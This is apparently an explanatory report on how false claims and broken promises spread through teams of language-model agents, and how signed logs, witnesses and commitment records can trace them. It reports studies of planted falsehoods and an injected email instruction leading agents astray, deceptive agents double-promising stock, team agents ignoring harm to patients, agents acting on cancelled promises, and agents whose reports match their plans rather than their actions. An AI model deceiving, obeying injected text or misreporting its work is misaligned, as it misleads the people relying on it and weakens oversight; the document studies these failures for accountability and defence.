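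Xie and colleagues do not discuss the zero. They give threshold margins for a star and a fully connected group but not for a chain, and they call the threshold a theoretical heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. The update equation still works for chains, so an investigator can use it and ignore the threshold. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a method that suits chains better. It measures how each agent responds to erroneous input, then combines those responses along the path the messages took. The prediction therefore depends on where the error enters and which agent's output counts as the result.

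### Entry points and late corrections

Xie and colleagues used six common software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions, usually the first agent's.

| Network | Frameworks | Agents that adopted the notice | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain, MetaGPT | 89%, 100% | One agent after another |
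| Star | LangGraph, CrewAI | 100%, 100% | A jump once the central agent adopts it |
| Shared chat | AutoGen, CAMEL | 100%, 100% | Nearly everyone within three steps |

Several of these teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the notice. In the two star networks, planting the notice with the central agent infected every agent. Planting it with an ordinary worker infected only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because a worker's claim reaches the others only if the central agent repeats it. In the supplier example, Planner is at the center and Supplier is on the edge, so a check by Planner would protect more agents than a check by Assembler.

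The near-total infection rates probably overstate the danger, since agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. When the researchers instead stated a false claim bluntly in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the team's final product. When they worded it as a routine or urgent part of the team's work, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Supplier's promise is more like a claim worded as part of the team's work, because Planner expects a supplier to promise parts.

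Correction becomes harder with time because agents build further work on the falsehood. A correction on Monday contradicts one message, but by Wednesday it would contradict a schedule, a cancelled order and a promise to Retailer, which all agree with one another. Xie and colleagues found one round of contaminated work when they intervened at step 2 and an average of 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. This is rather weak support for the argument, because more contaminated work by a later step is almost inevitable and they did not measure how often the later corrections failed.

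*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) has more direct evidence, from a sequence of agents that process financial figures. Checking only at the end lowered the share of invented figures that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. By then, an agent might have used an invented figure to calculate an "8.3%" annual increase, so the checker no longer had the number it needed to check. Removing the deceiver may not help much either. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the deceptive agent had left. Observers with no first-hand evidence made the group less sure of the wrong answer but didn't lead it to the right one.

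If Supplier admits the truth to Planner on Wednesday, the correction still has to reach Assembler while it can still reorder, and then reach Retailer. Relaying the correction can distort it as easily as relaying the promise did.

### Why false facts can fade and false promises may not

Errors don't always grow as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, an index of unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% persisted as errors and 7.3% got worse. The agents also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some true claims, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

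Some of this improvement came from changing models. The averages by model exactly match the averages by position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in the main runs and Llama 3, which had the lowest error index of the three models, always went third. But when Jamshidi and colleagues put GPT-5.3 last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first, so seeing other agents' answers seems to have helped too.

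Every agent in these chains saw the original question and could compare earlier answers with what it had learned in training. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) found that a biased judgment faded in the same way. Three agents assessed the same official evidence in turn, but only the first also read comments that favoured one side. The comments shifted the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. Each later agent could return to the evidence, which limited the previous agent's influence.

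Assembler has nothing comparable to return to, because a promise usually can't be checked before its deadline. Agents can look for signs that the promise will be kept, such as a haulier's booking, but otherwise δ for a promise may be close to zero until the deadline. The encouraging results about DNA therefore apply poorly to false declarations of intent.

The adoption rate, β, could also differ, but in the other direction. In the coding experiments of Khatua and colleagues, the largest group of failures came from agents that ignored a partner's clearly stated plan. This suggests that β may be lower for plans than for facts, at least when an agent has its own task. None of these studies estimated β or δ for declarations of intent, so the 2.1-fold growth in the worked example may not apply to them.

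The model also omits two features of promises. It covers only claims that are false from the start, but a promise can be sincere when made and become false only when the agent changes its plan. The model also follows one claim at a time. Retailer never received the claim about the parts, so the test for adoption, which requires the claim to be in an agent's input, would miss Retailer. An investigator has to follow Assembler's new promise as well as Supplier's old one.

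### Why agents in teams check less

Several agents could have asked whether the parts were on their way, but none did. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams are less likely to check for problems with the whole system, or to fix those they find. The paper calls this diffusion of responsibility, after the research on bystanders who fail to help when others are present.

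In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is.

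To explain the sepsis gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models and fell to 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. Whether an agent tried to fix the problem explained the largest part of that drop. Agents in teams sometimes saw the harm but treated it as somebody else's job or explained it away.

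This evidence is only suggestive. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the agents were Claude models.

Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Agents usually stay within their assigned tasks for good reason, since an agent that freely changes other agents' work can do damage. But a problem outside everyone's tasks can then go unfixed.

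This finding should apply to promises better than the results on fading errors do, because it concerns who takes charge of a problem more than what kind of claim caused it. Planner's task is to make the schedule, and Assembler's is to run the line. Checker has to confirm the shipment, but no agent has to act if Checker says nothing. The corresponding remedy would be to make one agent responsible for finding out by Wednesday whether the parts have left, and to authorize it to place the backup order if they have not.

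Agents do better when they are explicitly told to check, though models differ. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models had to review their teammates' logs for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, Google's Argon wrongly gave the all-clear in 6% of runs, while OpenAI's Astra and Sol read all sixteen logs every time.

### Recording where claims and beliefs came from

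To contain falsehoods, Xie and colleagues wrote software that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It records where each claim came from and compares it with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the software sends it back to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either checks uncertain claims before passing them on or passes them on with a warning.

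Averaged over three frameworks, the final product was free of the planted falsehood in 89% of runs with the defence's fastest setting and 94% with its strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each usable, uninfected result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest. Most of the benefit depended on blocking messages. When the researchers removed blocking but kept the records and checks, only 3.1% of runs were free of the falsehood, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence.

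The confirmed facts would neither imply nor contradict Supplier's promise, so this software would usually pass it on with a warning. The warning is still useful because it restores the uncertainty that agents tend to drop when they relay a claim. The software can also replay old message logs to find where a falsehood entered, although Xie and colleagues do not report how often it would identify the right agent. To do this, the software would need the messages, which may be split among several companies.

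For promises, a record of which commitment depends on which would be more useful. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes one in which each delegated task has an entry with its terms, its current status, and links to the tasks it supports. If Assembler had delegated the supply of parts to Planner, and Planner had delegated it to Supplier, then anyone could follow the links from a cancelled delivery to the work that relied on it. The system covers only delegated tasks, so it would miss a case where Planner only mentioned the delivery to Assembler.

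*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should also record how their beliefs change. A belief here is a stored claim that guides an agent's actions, whether or not a language model believes things as people do. Each entry would include the belief's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and its vulnerability to manipulation. The software would reject a large change that rests on little evidence and exploits such a vulnerability. It would also check whether agents' sources were independent before letting their agreement strengthen a belief, which might stop Assembler from counting Supplier's promise twice.

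The proposal has had only limited testing. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a prototype reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks through tools and memory, it reduced the share that succeeded from 6.5% to zero. Neither set of tests covered a belief passing from one agent to another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer could accumulate errors of its own and expose how easily a user's beliefs can be swayed, and that harm would still be hard to attribute when the agent and its environment both contributed.

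Another difficulty is that a language model would write many of the entries. The coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study wrote final reports that resembled their plans more than their actions, and a belief record written after the event could have the same flaw. An entry Assembler made on Monday, before cancelling the backup order, would be better evidence. It could show that Assembler relied on a single message from Planner and did not know who made the promise.

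## Records that prove who declared what to whom

Assembler's records may show what it believed on Monday, but Planner can still deny sending the message, and Supplier can deny promising anything. An investigator needs records that neither can later deny. Research on such records grew out of *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed a puzzle about treacherous generals.

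### Three generals and two buyers

Lamport and colleagues represent the parts of a computer system as generals who have surrounded a city. The generals communicate only by messenger and must all follow one plan, to attack or to retreat, but some may be traitors who tell one colleague one thing and another the opposite. A "traitor" is any part of the system that fails by sending conflicting information, with or without malice. The problem reduces to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

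With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor makes this impossible. The table shows two situations in which Lieutenant 1 is loyal.

| Traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "The commander said retreat" |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "The commander said retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 2. If the traitor is Lieutenant 2, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't rule this out, so it has to attack even when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 has to obey the order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

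A group of generals can outvote its traitors if more than two thirds of its members are loyal, so coping with one traitor takes four generals. But the vote does not always identify the traitor. Suppose Lieutenants 1 and 2 received orders to attack, and Lieutenant 3 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can follow the majority and attack, but cannot tell whether Lieutenant 3 is lying or the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order.

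Signed orders remove the doubt about who lied. A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message with a private key, which nobody else should hold. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the message has changed. If the commander signs "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, and each forwards what it received, both hold two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed, so they know the commander is the traitor. They can also act alike if they follow the same rule for conflicting orders, such as always retreating.

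Suppose Supplier has only 400 parts, and on Monday it promises all of them to both Planner and Exporter, an agent that buys for another factory. This is equivocation, which means telling different parties incompatible things about the same matter. If Exporter tells Planner, "Supplier has promised those parts to me", Planner, like Lieutenant 1, can't tell whether Supplier promised the parts twice or Exporter is bluffing to make Planner look elsewhere. If Supplier signs its promises, Exporter can forward the one it received, and Planner can check the signature.

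The two promises must actually conflict, however. "Attack" and "retreat" conflict because the commander has to send everyone the same order, but Supplier could keep both of its promises if it had 800 parts. To show a conflict, either the messages would have to name a particular lot and reserve it for one buyer, or the investigator would need a reliable record of the stock. The messages would also need times or sequence numbers, because an honest answer can change. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock while it is advancing, so one gets the old time and the other the new. Supplier could likewise truthfully offer 400 parts at nine o'clock and none at ten.

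Signatures would also have helped with the message that Planner garbled. In the generals' procedure, a lieutenant adds its own signature to the signed order and forwards both. If Planner had done this with Supplier's promise, Assembler would have received the exact wording, including any condition, along with proof of who wrote it and who passed it on. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this property transferable authentication. The network card it describes also numbers every outgoing message from a counter that the rest of the computer can't reset, so a machine can't send two versions of the same numbered message. That blocks one kind of equivocation, but the card would not detect that messages 12 and 13 promise the same parts.

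### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

A signature protects one message. It does not reveal whether Supplier left another message out of its records, or wrote a message on Friday and dated it Monday. Detecting either requires a log whose entries depend on one another.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is not feasible in practice. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, use

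*hₖ* = H(*hₖ*₋₁ ‖ *sₖ* ‖ *tₖ* ‖ H(*cₖ*)),

where H is the hash function, *sₖ* is the entry's sequence number, *tₖ* its type (such as "sent" or "received"), *cₖ* its content, and ‖ joins the items end to end. If Supplier alters Monday's entry, every later fingerprint changes too. This makes the log tamper-evident, but only if somebody else holds one of the old fingerprints. A Supplier that keeps them all to itself can rewrite the log and recompute the whole chain.

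A Merkle tree instead combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of 1,024 entries, Supplier would have to provide only ten other fingerprints. It could therefore show Planner the entry about Planner's order without revealing its dealings with other customers.

Some systems also protect against backdating by changing the private key over time. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) uses such keys. Once a computer has moved to a new key and destroyed the old one, an intruder who takes it over cannot sign messages for an earlier period. A dishonest Supplier could keep its old keys, so Planner is safer obtaining a signed fingerprint of the log on Monday.

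### How PeerReview works

PeerReview is a general system for catching computers that break the rules of a shared protocol. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has the same structure as Supplier's double promise. A server with 10 units of storage to lend grants 5 to one client and 8 to another. Each client sees an ordinary reply to its own request, and the server can keep a separate, consistent log for each of them. The clients must combine what they know to discover that the server has lent 13 units.

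In PeerReview, every computer logs all the messages it sends and receives. Before Supplier sends its promise, it writes a "sent" entry in its log, signs the entry's sequence number and fingerprint, and attaches the signature to the message. Planner can recompute the fingerprint, and it discards the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it writes a "received" entry and returns a signed acknowledgment with a fingerprint of its own log. Each side now holds evidence that the other has logged the exchange. Because every fingerprint covers all the earlier entries, each side has also committed to its log up to that point.

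Supplier also has a set of witnesses, other computers assigned to check it. Planner and Exporter both forward the signed fingerprints they have received to these witnesses. From time to time, a witness requests every entry between the earliest and latest fingerprints from Supplier. An honest Supplier can produce one chain that contains all the fingerprints it has signed. If Supplier has kept one log for Planner and another for Exporter, no single chain will contain them all, and the signed fingerprints prove the deception.

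The witness then audits Supplier's behaviour. It starts a reference program, which defines how a correct computer would respond, from a saved state in Supplier's log. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the program's outputs with the logged ones. In the storage example, the replay would fail at the second grant because the program would not have lent units it no longer had. The witness can pass the log and signatures to any other computer, which can repeat the test.

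If a computer does not answer a witness or acknowledge a message, the others treat it as suspect until it responds. They collect evidence from the witnesses, so they all eventually receive evidence of the same faults. PeerReview distinguishes suspicion from exposure, which requires proof. Checker's silence on Wednesday could lead only to suspicion, because a slow network could have the same effect.

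Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this design:

- **Completeness.** If a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct computer, directly or through a series of messages, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect a culprit. A computer that never acknowledges a correct computer's message will also remain under suspicion.
- **Accuracy.** No correct computer ever exposes another correct one or suspects it forever, so an honest computer can always clear itself.

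The culprit named under completeness may be an accomplice that passed on the consequences of a fault and hid the messages that would have revealed it, rather than the agent that started the fault. An honest Planner would hand over Supplier's messages, but if Planner colluded with Supplier, the witnesses might be able to catch only Planner.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- A correct computer always gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
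- Witnesses have a reference program for every computer they check.
- Messages between correct computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can forge a correct computer's signature or defeat the hash function, and each key belongs to a single fixed identity. A culprit could otherwise return under a new name.
- For every computer, either it or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

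Even then, replay misses some falsehoods. It takes outside inputs as given, so it would not detect a faulty weather station reporting a light breeze as a gale, or Supplier logging a late steel delivery that never happened. PeerReview also cannot detect conduct that the protocol allows. If the rules let a supplier promise parts and then sell them elsewhere, a replay will find nothing wrong with Tuesday's sale.

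Guaranteeing detection also requires many witnesses. In a system of 1,000 computers, of which up to a tenth may be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses. By the formula in the PeerReview paper, nine are enough if a one-in-a-million chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses is acceptable. Haeberlen and colleagues found that the version with guaranteed detection was practical for hundreds of computers, and that versions with a small risk of missing a fault could grow much larger. They recommend keeping logs for months, since evidence may surface late.

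### Naming culprits after an agreement fails

Buyers could avoid depending on Supplier's log by using a shared register. Suppose four computers belonging to different firms record who has a claim on the 400 parts, and a claim counts once three of the computers have signed it. If Planner and Exporter each present a claim with three signatures, at least two of the four computers must have signed both claims, which a computer following the rules would never do.

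This works for larger groups as well. Many agreement protocols use *n* = 3*t* + 1 computers to tolerate *t* faulty ones, and require 2*t* + 1 signatures for a decision. Any two sets of signers share at least

2(2*t* + 1) − (3*t* + 1) = *t* + 1

computers. If two decisions conflict, all the computers in the overlap are culprits, and the signatures prove it.

Fault is harder to prove if the conflicting decisions come from different rounds, because an honest computer may sometimes change its vote. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers how many culprits the evidence can identify in that case, and how many honest computers must hand over their message records, or transcripts. In a protocol called PBFT, a computer that has voted to finalise a decision must report this to the leader of the next round. A culprit can vote for Planner's claim, then report an older position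 as if the vote had never taken place, so that honest computers that missed the vote accept Exporter's claim. The culprit's signed report then contradicts its signed vote. The new leader circulates the reports, so the transcript of one honest computer can be enough to convict *t* + 1 culprits.

HotStuff, a later protocol, reduces communication by not circulating those reports. A computer may switch its vote if it has seen recent enough support for the other decision, so a suspicious vote can't prove fault unless it also records which support the voter relied on. Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of HotStuff that differ only in what a vote records about that support, along with two versions of PBFT.

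| Protocol version | Evidence in the votes | Honest transcripts needed | Culprits identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | Signatures that anyone can check | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| PBFT with shared-key codes | Codes that the recipient could have made | Even all are too few | 0 |
| HotStuff-view | Round number of the earlier support | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| HotStuff-hash | Fingerprint of the earlier support | *t* + 1 | *t* + 1 |
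| HotStuff-null | No reference to the earlier support | All 2*t* | 1 |

The versions of each protocol reach agreement equally well as long as no more than *t* computers are faulty, so their designers had no operational reason to prefer the one that preserves evidence. With HotStuff-hash, an investigator has to find someone who kept the message that matches the fingerprint. With HotStuff-null, a culprit can refuse to produce the message it relied on, and nothing links its vote to a particular message.

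Shared-key codes fail for a different reason. The sender and recipient authenticate messages with the same secret key, so the recipient knows the sender wrote a message but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have written it too. Sheng and colleagues prove this by describing two situations with different culprits but identical transcripts. Any method that accuses the culprit in one situation accuses an honest computer in the other, as in the three generals problem.

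Even with signatures, no evidence from the honest computers can convict anybody if more than 2*t* computers are faulty. Protocols that use only 2*t* + 1 computers and rely on messages arriving within a known time can never identify more than one culprit. Many business systems use simpler protocols that assume computers may crash but will not lie. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an addition to these protocols that guarantees proof against at least one culprit if dishonesty breaks the agreement. In tests on Raft, a widely used protocol, the addition kept 87.8% of peak throughput and increased delay by 46%, with less overhead than PeerReview.

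The HotStuff comparison suggests that when Planner relays Supplier's promise to Assembler, its message should identify the promise it relies on. A fingerprint of the promise would be enough as long as somebody keeps the original. If Planner enclosed the signed promise itself, Assembler could prove the link without anyone's help.

### Why replay fails for language models

PeerReview's audit step does not work for agents built on language models. These models usually generate text partly at random, and small rounding differences between machines can change the result even with the randomness turned off. A witness that reran Supplier on Monday's inputs might get "I will deliver by Thursday" the first time and "I will aim for Friday" the next. PeerReview treats any mismatch as proof of a fault, so it would report honest agents as faulty.

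Even with the randomness fixed, nobody would have a reference program that defines correct behaviour for an agent told to "look after customers and protect our margins". Neither the instruction nor the model determines whether Supplier should have refused Tuesday's higher offer.

A witness can still audit the ordinary software around the model by treating the model's outputs as recorded inputs and replaying only that software. This would show, for example, whether the software sent the message that the model had written, or whether it ignored a rule requiring human approval. The audit would accept the model's own choices without checking them, as it does the weather station's report.

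An operator can also pin the model, which means preserving its exact version, instructions, settings and random seed. If the computation is also fully repeatable, a witness can rerun it to confirm that this model produced this message from these inputs. This would expose an operator who had edited the message or substituted another model, but not a model that makes false declarations, because a pinned Supplier that made an insincere promise on Monday would make the same promise in the rerun. The witness also needs access to the model, which an operator using a commercial service may be unable to provide, and to its instructions, which the operator may want to keep private.

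If exact repetition is impossible, a witness can rerun the agent many times and see how often it behaves as recorded in the log. Suppose Supplier's log attributes Tuesday's sale to the model, but the model never makes that sale in 300 independent reruns. The true rate is then probably below 1%, since an event with a 1% chance would appear at least once in about 95% of such sets of reruns. This is a good reason to suspect that somebody altered the log or the inputs. But an agent that makes 1,000 similar decisions could still produce several outputs that rare, so statistical replay, unlike exact replay, can't prove tampering and can't support PeerReview's guarantee that an honest party is never convicted.

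For some purposes, auditors can check logs against simple rules instead of replaying a reference program. Haeberlen and colleagues describe an earlier storage system, CATS, that works this way. Checking that Supplier's outstanding promises never exceed its stock produces the same result every time, whatever model wrote the promises. Signatures, exchanged fingerprints and the search for divided logs don't depend on replay either, so auditors can still prove equivocation.

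### What current agent protocols sign

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is the best-known standard for messages between agents of different companies. Agents use it to find one another, delegate tasks and return results. Green, in *A2A v1.0.0 Is Live*, dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026, and Microsoft (2026) describes it as the first stable version. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Adoption is still limited. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted 5 users among 22 AI firms in November.

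Version 1.0 introduced signed Agent Cards, which describe agents. According to the vendor Waxell, the signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the card and that nobody has changed it since. Signing is optional, according to the vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, and the recipient still has to decide which signers to trust. More importantly for tracing, the signature covers the card but not the messages the agent sends later. Planner could use a signed card to check that it had found the real Supplier, but not to prove Monday's promise. An encrypted connection would not prove it either, because encryption in transit protects a message on its way but doesn't leave Planner a signed copy to show to Assembler.

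Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose adding a signed log on top of A2A and similar protocols. Every message, tool call, delegation and payment would produce an entry with the agent's identity, the details of the action, its result, the time and the fingerprint of the previous entry. A protected component called the kernel would hold the private key and sign each entry, so that someone who took control of the language model could not rewrite earlier ones. A separate identity card would tie the agent to its developer, code, operator and deployment, so an investigator could more easily trace a signature to an organisation that can answer for it.

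Zou and colleagues go too far in stating that, unless somebody has compromised the kernel, a valid signature and identity card establish that the agent performed the recorded action. An intruder who controls the agent can't extract the key, but may be able to get the kernel to sign a new entry describing something that never happened. A chain of signed entries also can't show by itself that Supplier has no second chain, so PeerReview has recipients pass fingerprints to witnesses. In InterSAGE, lodging fingerprints with an outside service is optional. The proposal is a design paper without performance tests, and its detailed security proofs are still to come.

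The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has received several proposals for agent audit records. They differ in whom an investigator must trust. The *Agent Audit Trail* draft links records in a hash chain but makes signatures optional, and without signatures an operator could rewrite its log and recompute the hashes. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) therefore proposes that an independent party keep the evidence instead of the operator. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a governance platform, rather than the agent, signs the entries, but the log covers events such as an agent's creation and the withdrawal of its identity, not its promises to others.

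An IETF draft for an *Agent Record* is the closest of these proposals to PeerReview. Each agent has its own log, and independent witnesses countersign the root hash of a Merkle tree. One registry already runs it. Countersigning makes past entries hard to alter, but the witnesses don't replay the agent's behaviour.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for messages and session details. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how such pieces could fit together. An earlier version, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026), combines evidence about the machine that produced a record with an entry in a transparency log, so that nobody can later deny the record existed. It also gives auditors the task of tracking how an agent's permissions change over time, which would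 matter if Supplier's operator had withdrawn its authority to sell on Monday afternoon.

None of these documents is an IETF standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after about six months unless a new one replaces it.

| Proposal | Version | Expiry date of that version |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | February 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Emirdag | April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
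| Hood | May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |

Cowper (2026) noted in May, in *IETF Agent Audit Trail*, that the Agent Audit Trail draft was due to lapse on 29 September 2026. An operator that adopts any of these formats now may therefore have to change its records later, and cannot assume that its trading partners will use the same format.

### From a signature to an intention

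A valid signature on Monday's promise proves that somebody used a particular key to sign those exact words. A certificate or identity card can connect the key to Supplier and its operator. Investigators need further evidence to show how the words came about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the component that chooses an action may be separate from the software that holds the credentials. So if a customer hid an instruction in an email and the model obeyed it by promising the parts, the software would sign that promise like any other.

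If a declaration is a public commitment, the signed message can bind Supplier regardless of what produced the words, much as a signed payment mandate fixes what a customer has authorised. But the signature doesn't show whether Supplier meant the promise or was able to keep it.

Two signed promises of the same parts are stronger evidence, since Supplier could not have kept both, but they too have an innocent explanation. Supplier's operator might run two copies of the agent without shared memory, one dealing with Planner and the other with Exporter, so that each has no record of the other's promise. Neither copy would have lied, though the operator would still be answerable for a system that sells the same stock twice. A log of what each copy had received before it signed could test that explanation. If the copy that wrote to Planner had already received Supplier's promise to Exporter, the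 information was available to it, though the model may still have overlooked it.

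## Checking what was done against what was declared

A signed message can prove that Supplier promised 400 parts by Thursday. But if 390 parts reach the wrong loading bay at eleven on Thursday night, Planner and Supplier could honestly disagree about whether Supplier kept the promise. To avoid that disagreement, they have to agree on Monday what will count as delivery and how Supplier can withdraw.

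### Writing a promise that others can check

The records in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* contain most of what such a promise needs: an identifier and version number, the two agents, the outcome, the condition that triggers the obligation, the test for completion and the timing. Supplier's promise also needs a rule for withdrawing it. Here is the promise in that form.

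| Part | Supplier's promise | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Promise 71, version 1 | Which wording was in force? |
| Author | Supplier, for its operator | Who answers for it? |
| Recipient | Planner, which must forward any notice to Assembler | Who can insist on delivery or give it up? |
| Action | Deliver 400 type B parts to Assembler's loading bay | Will other parts or another address do? |
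| Condition | Steel reaches Supplier by 10:00 on Tuesday | Does Supplier owe anything if the steel is late? |
| Deadline | 17:00 on Thursday | When is a delivery late? |
| Test of fulfilment | The loading bay's scanner counts at least 400 parts | Whose count decides? |
| Withdrawal | Planner receives notice by 17:00 on Tuesday | Can Supplier change its mind? |

The time limit for notice depends on what the others can still do. If Assembler's backup firm takes orders until noon on Wednesday, notice on Tuesday leaves time to reorder, but notice on Thursday would come too late.

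The details also have to stay fixed. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) notes that an exchange that begins with a promise about figs can't end with a payment for jam. An apparent error in the same paper shows why deadlines need careful wording. In its example, a buyer has to pay within three days of payment, where the text presumably means delivery, so under the literal wording no payment could be late.

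### The stages of a commitment

Munindar Singh, Pınar Yolum and others have worked out the stages that a commitment can go through. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent),

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. Supplier's promise becomes

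C(Supplier, Planner, *steel by Tue 10:00*, *parts by Thu 17:00* ∨ *notice by Tue 17:00*),

where ∨ means "or". The notice has to appear in the formula because, under the rules of Telang and colleagues, a debtor that cancels after the antecedent has come true violates the commitment, however much warning it gives. Here, timely notice is a second way to fulfil the promise.

| Stage | What leads to it | In the example |
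|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor creates the commitment | Supplier sends the promise on Monday |
| Detached, or unconditional | The antecedent comes true | The steel arrives at 9:30 on Tuesday |
| Satisfied | The consequent comes true | The parts or the notice arrive in time |
| Violated | After the antecedent has come true, the consequent becomes impossible or the debtor cancels | No notice came on Tuesday, and 17:00 on Thursday passes without parts |
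| Expired | The antecedent becomes impossible | 10:00 on Tuesday passes without steel |
| Terminated | The debtor cancels while the commitment is conditional, or the creditor releases it | Planner tells Supplier that it no longer needs the parts |

Suppose the steel arrives on time and Supplier sells the parts to another customer at 14:00 on Tuesday. The commitment stays detached, because Supplier could still buy replacements. It is violated only at 17:00 on Thursday, when the line has already stopped. A promise with an earlier deadline, such as providing a haulier's booking number by 10:00 on Wednesday, would expose the problem while Assembler could still reorder.

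If the steel is late, the commitment expires and Supplier owes nothing, even if Planner left out the condition when it told Assembler about the parts.

Now suppose Supplier sends notice at 15:00 on Tuesday, an hour after the sale, and Planner acknowledges it. Supplier has kept its commitment as written. If Planner doesn't forward the notice, Planner is at fault, because it had accepted a duty to do so. If Planner forwards it at 16:00 and Assembler acknowledges it but doesn't reorder, Assembler is at fault. The acknowledgements matter because they show that the notice reached the agent that failed to act on it.

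Language-model agents often lose track of these stages. In the workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised task in 69% of runs even though the person it had made the promise to had cancelled the request directly. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then act anyway a few turns later. Letting agents keep a ledger of their promises nearly eliminated this error in four of five models. But without a rule about who may release a promise, the models recorded releases from people who had no authority to give them in 42% to 85% of runs. GPT-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the ledger and a written rule, compared with 49% with the rule alone. So an entry marked "released" in Supplier's ledger is weak evidence unless the investigator also has Planner's message.

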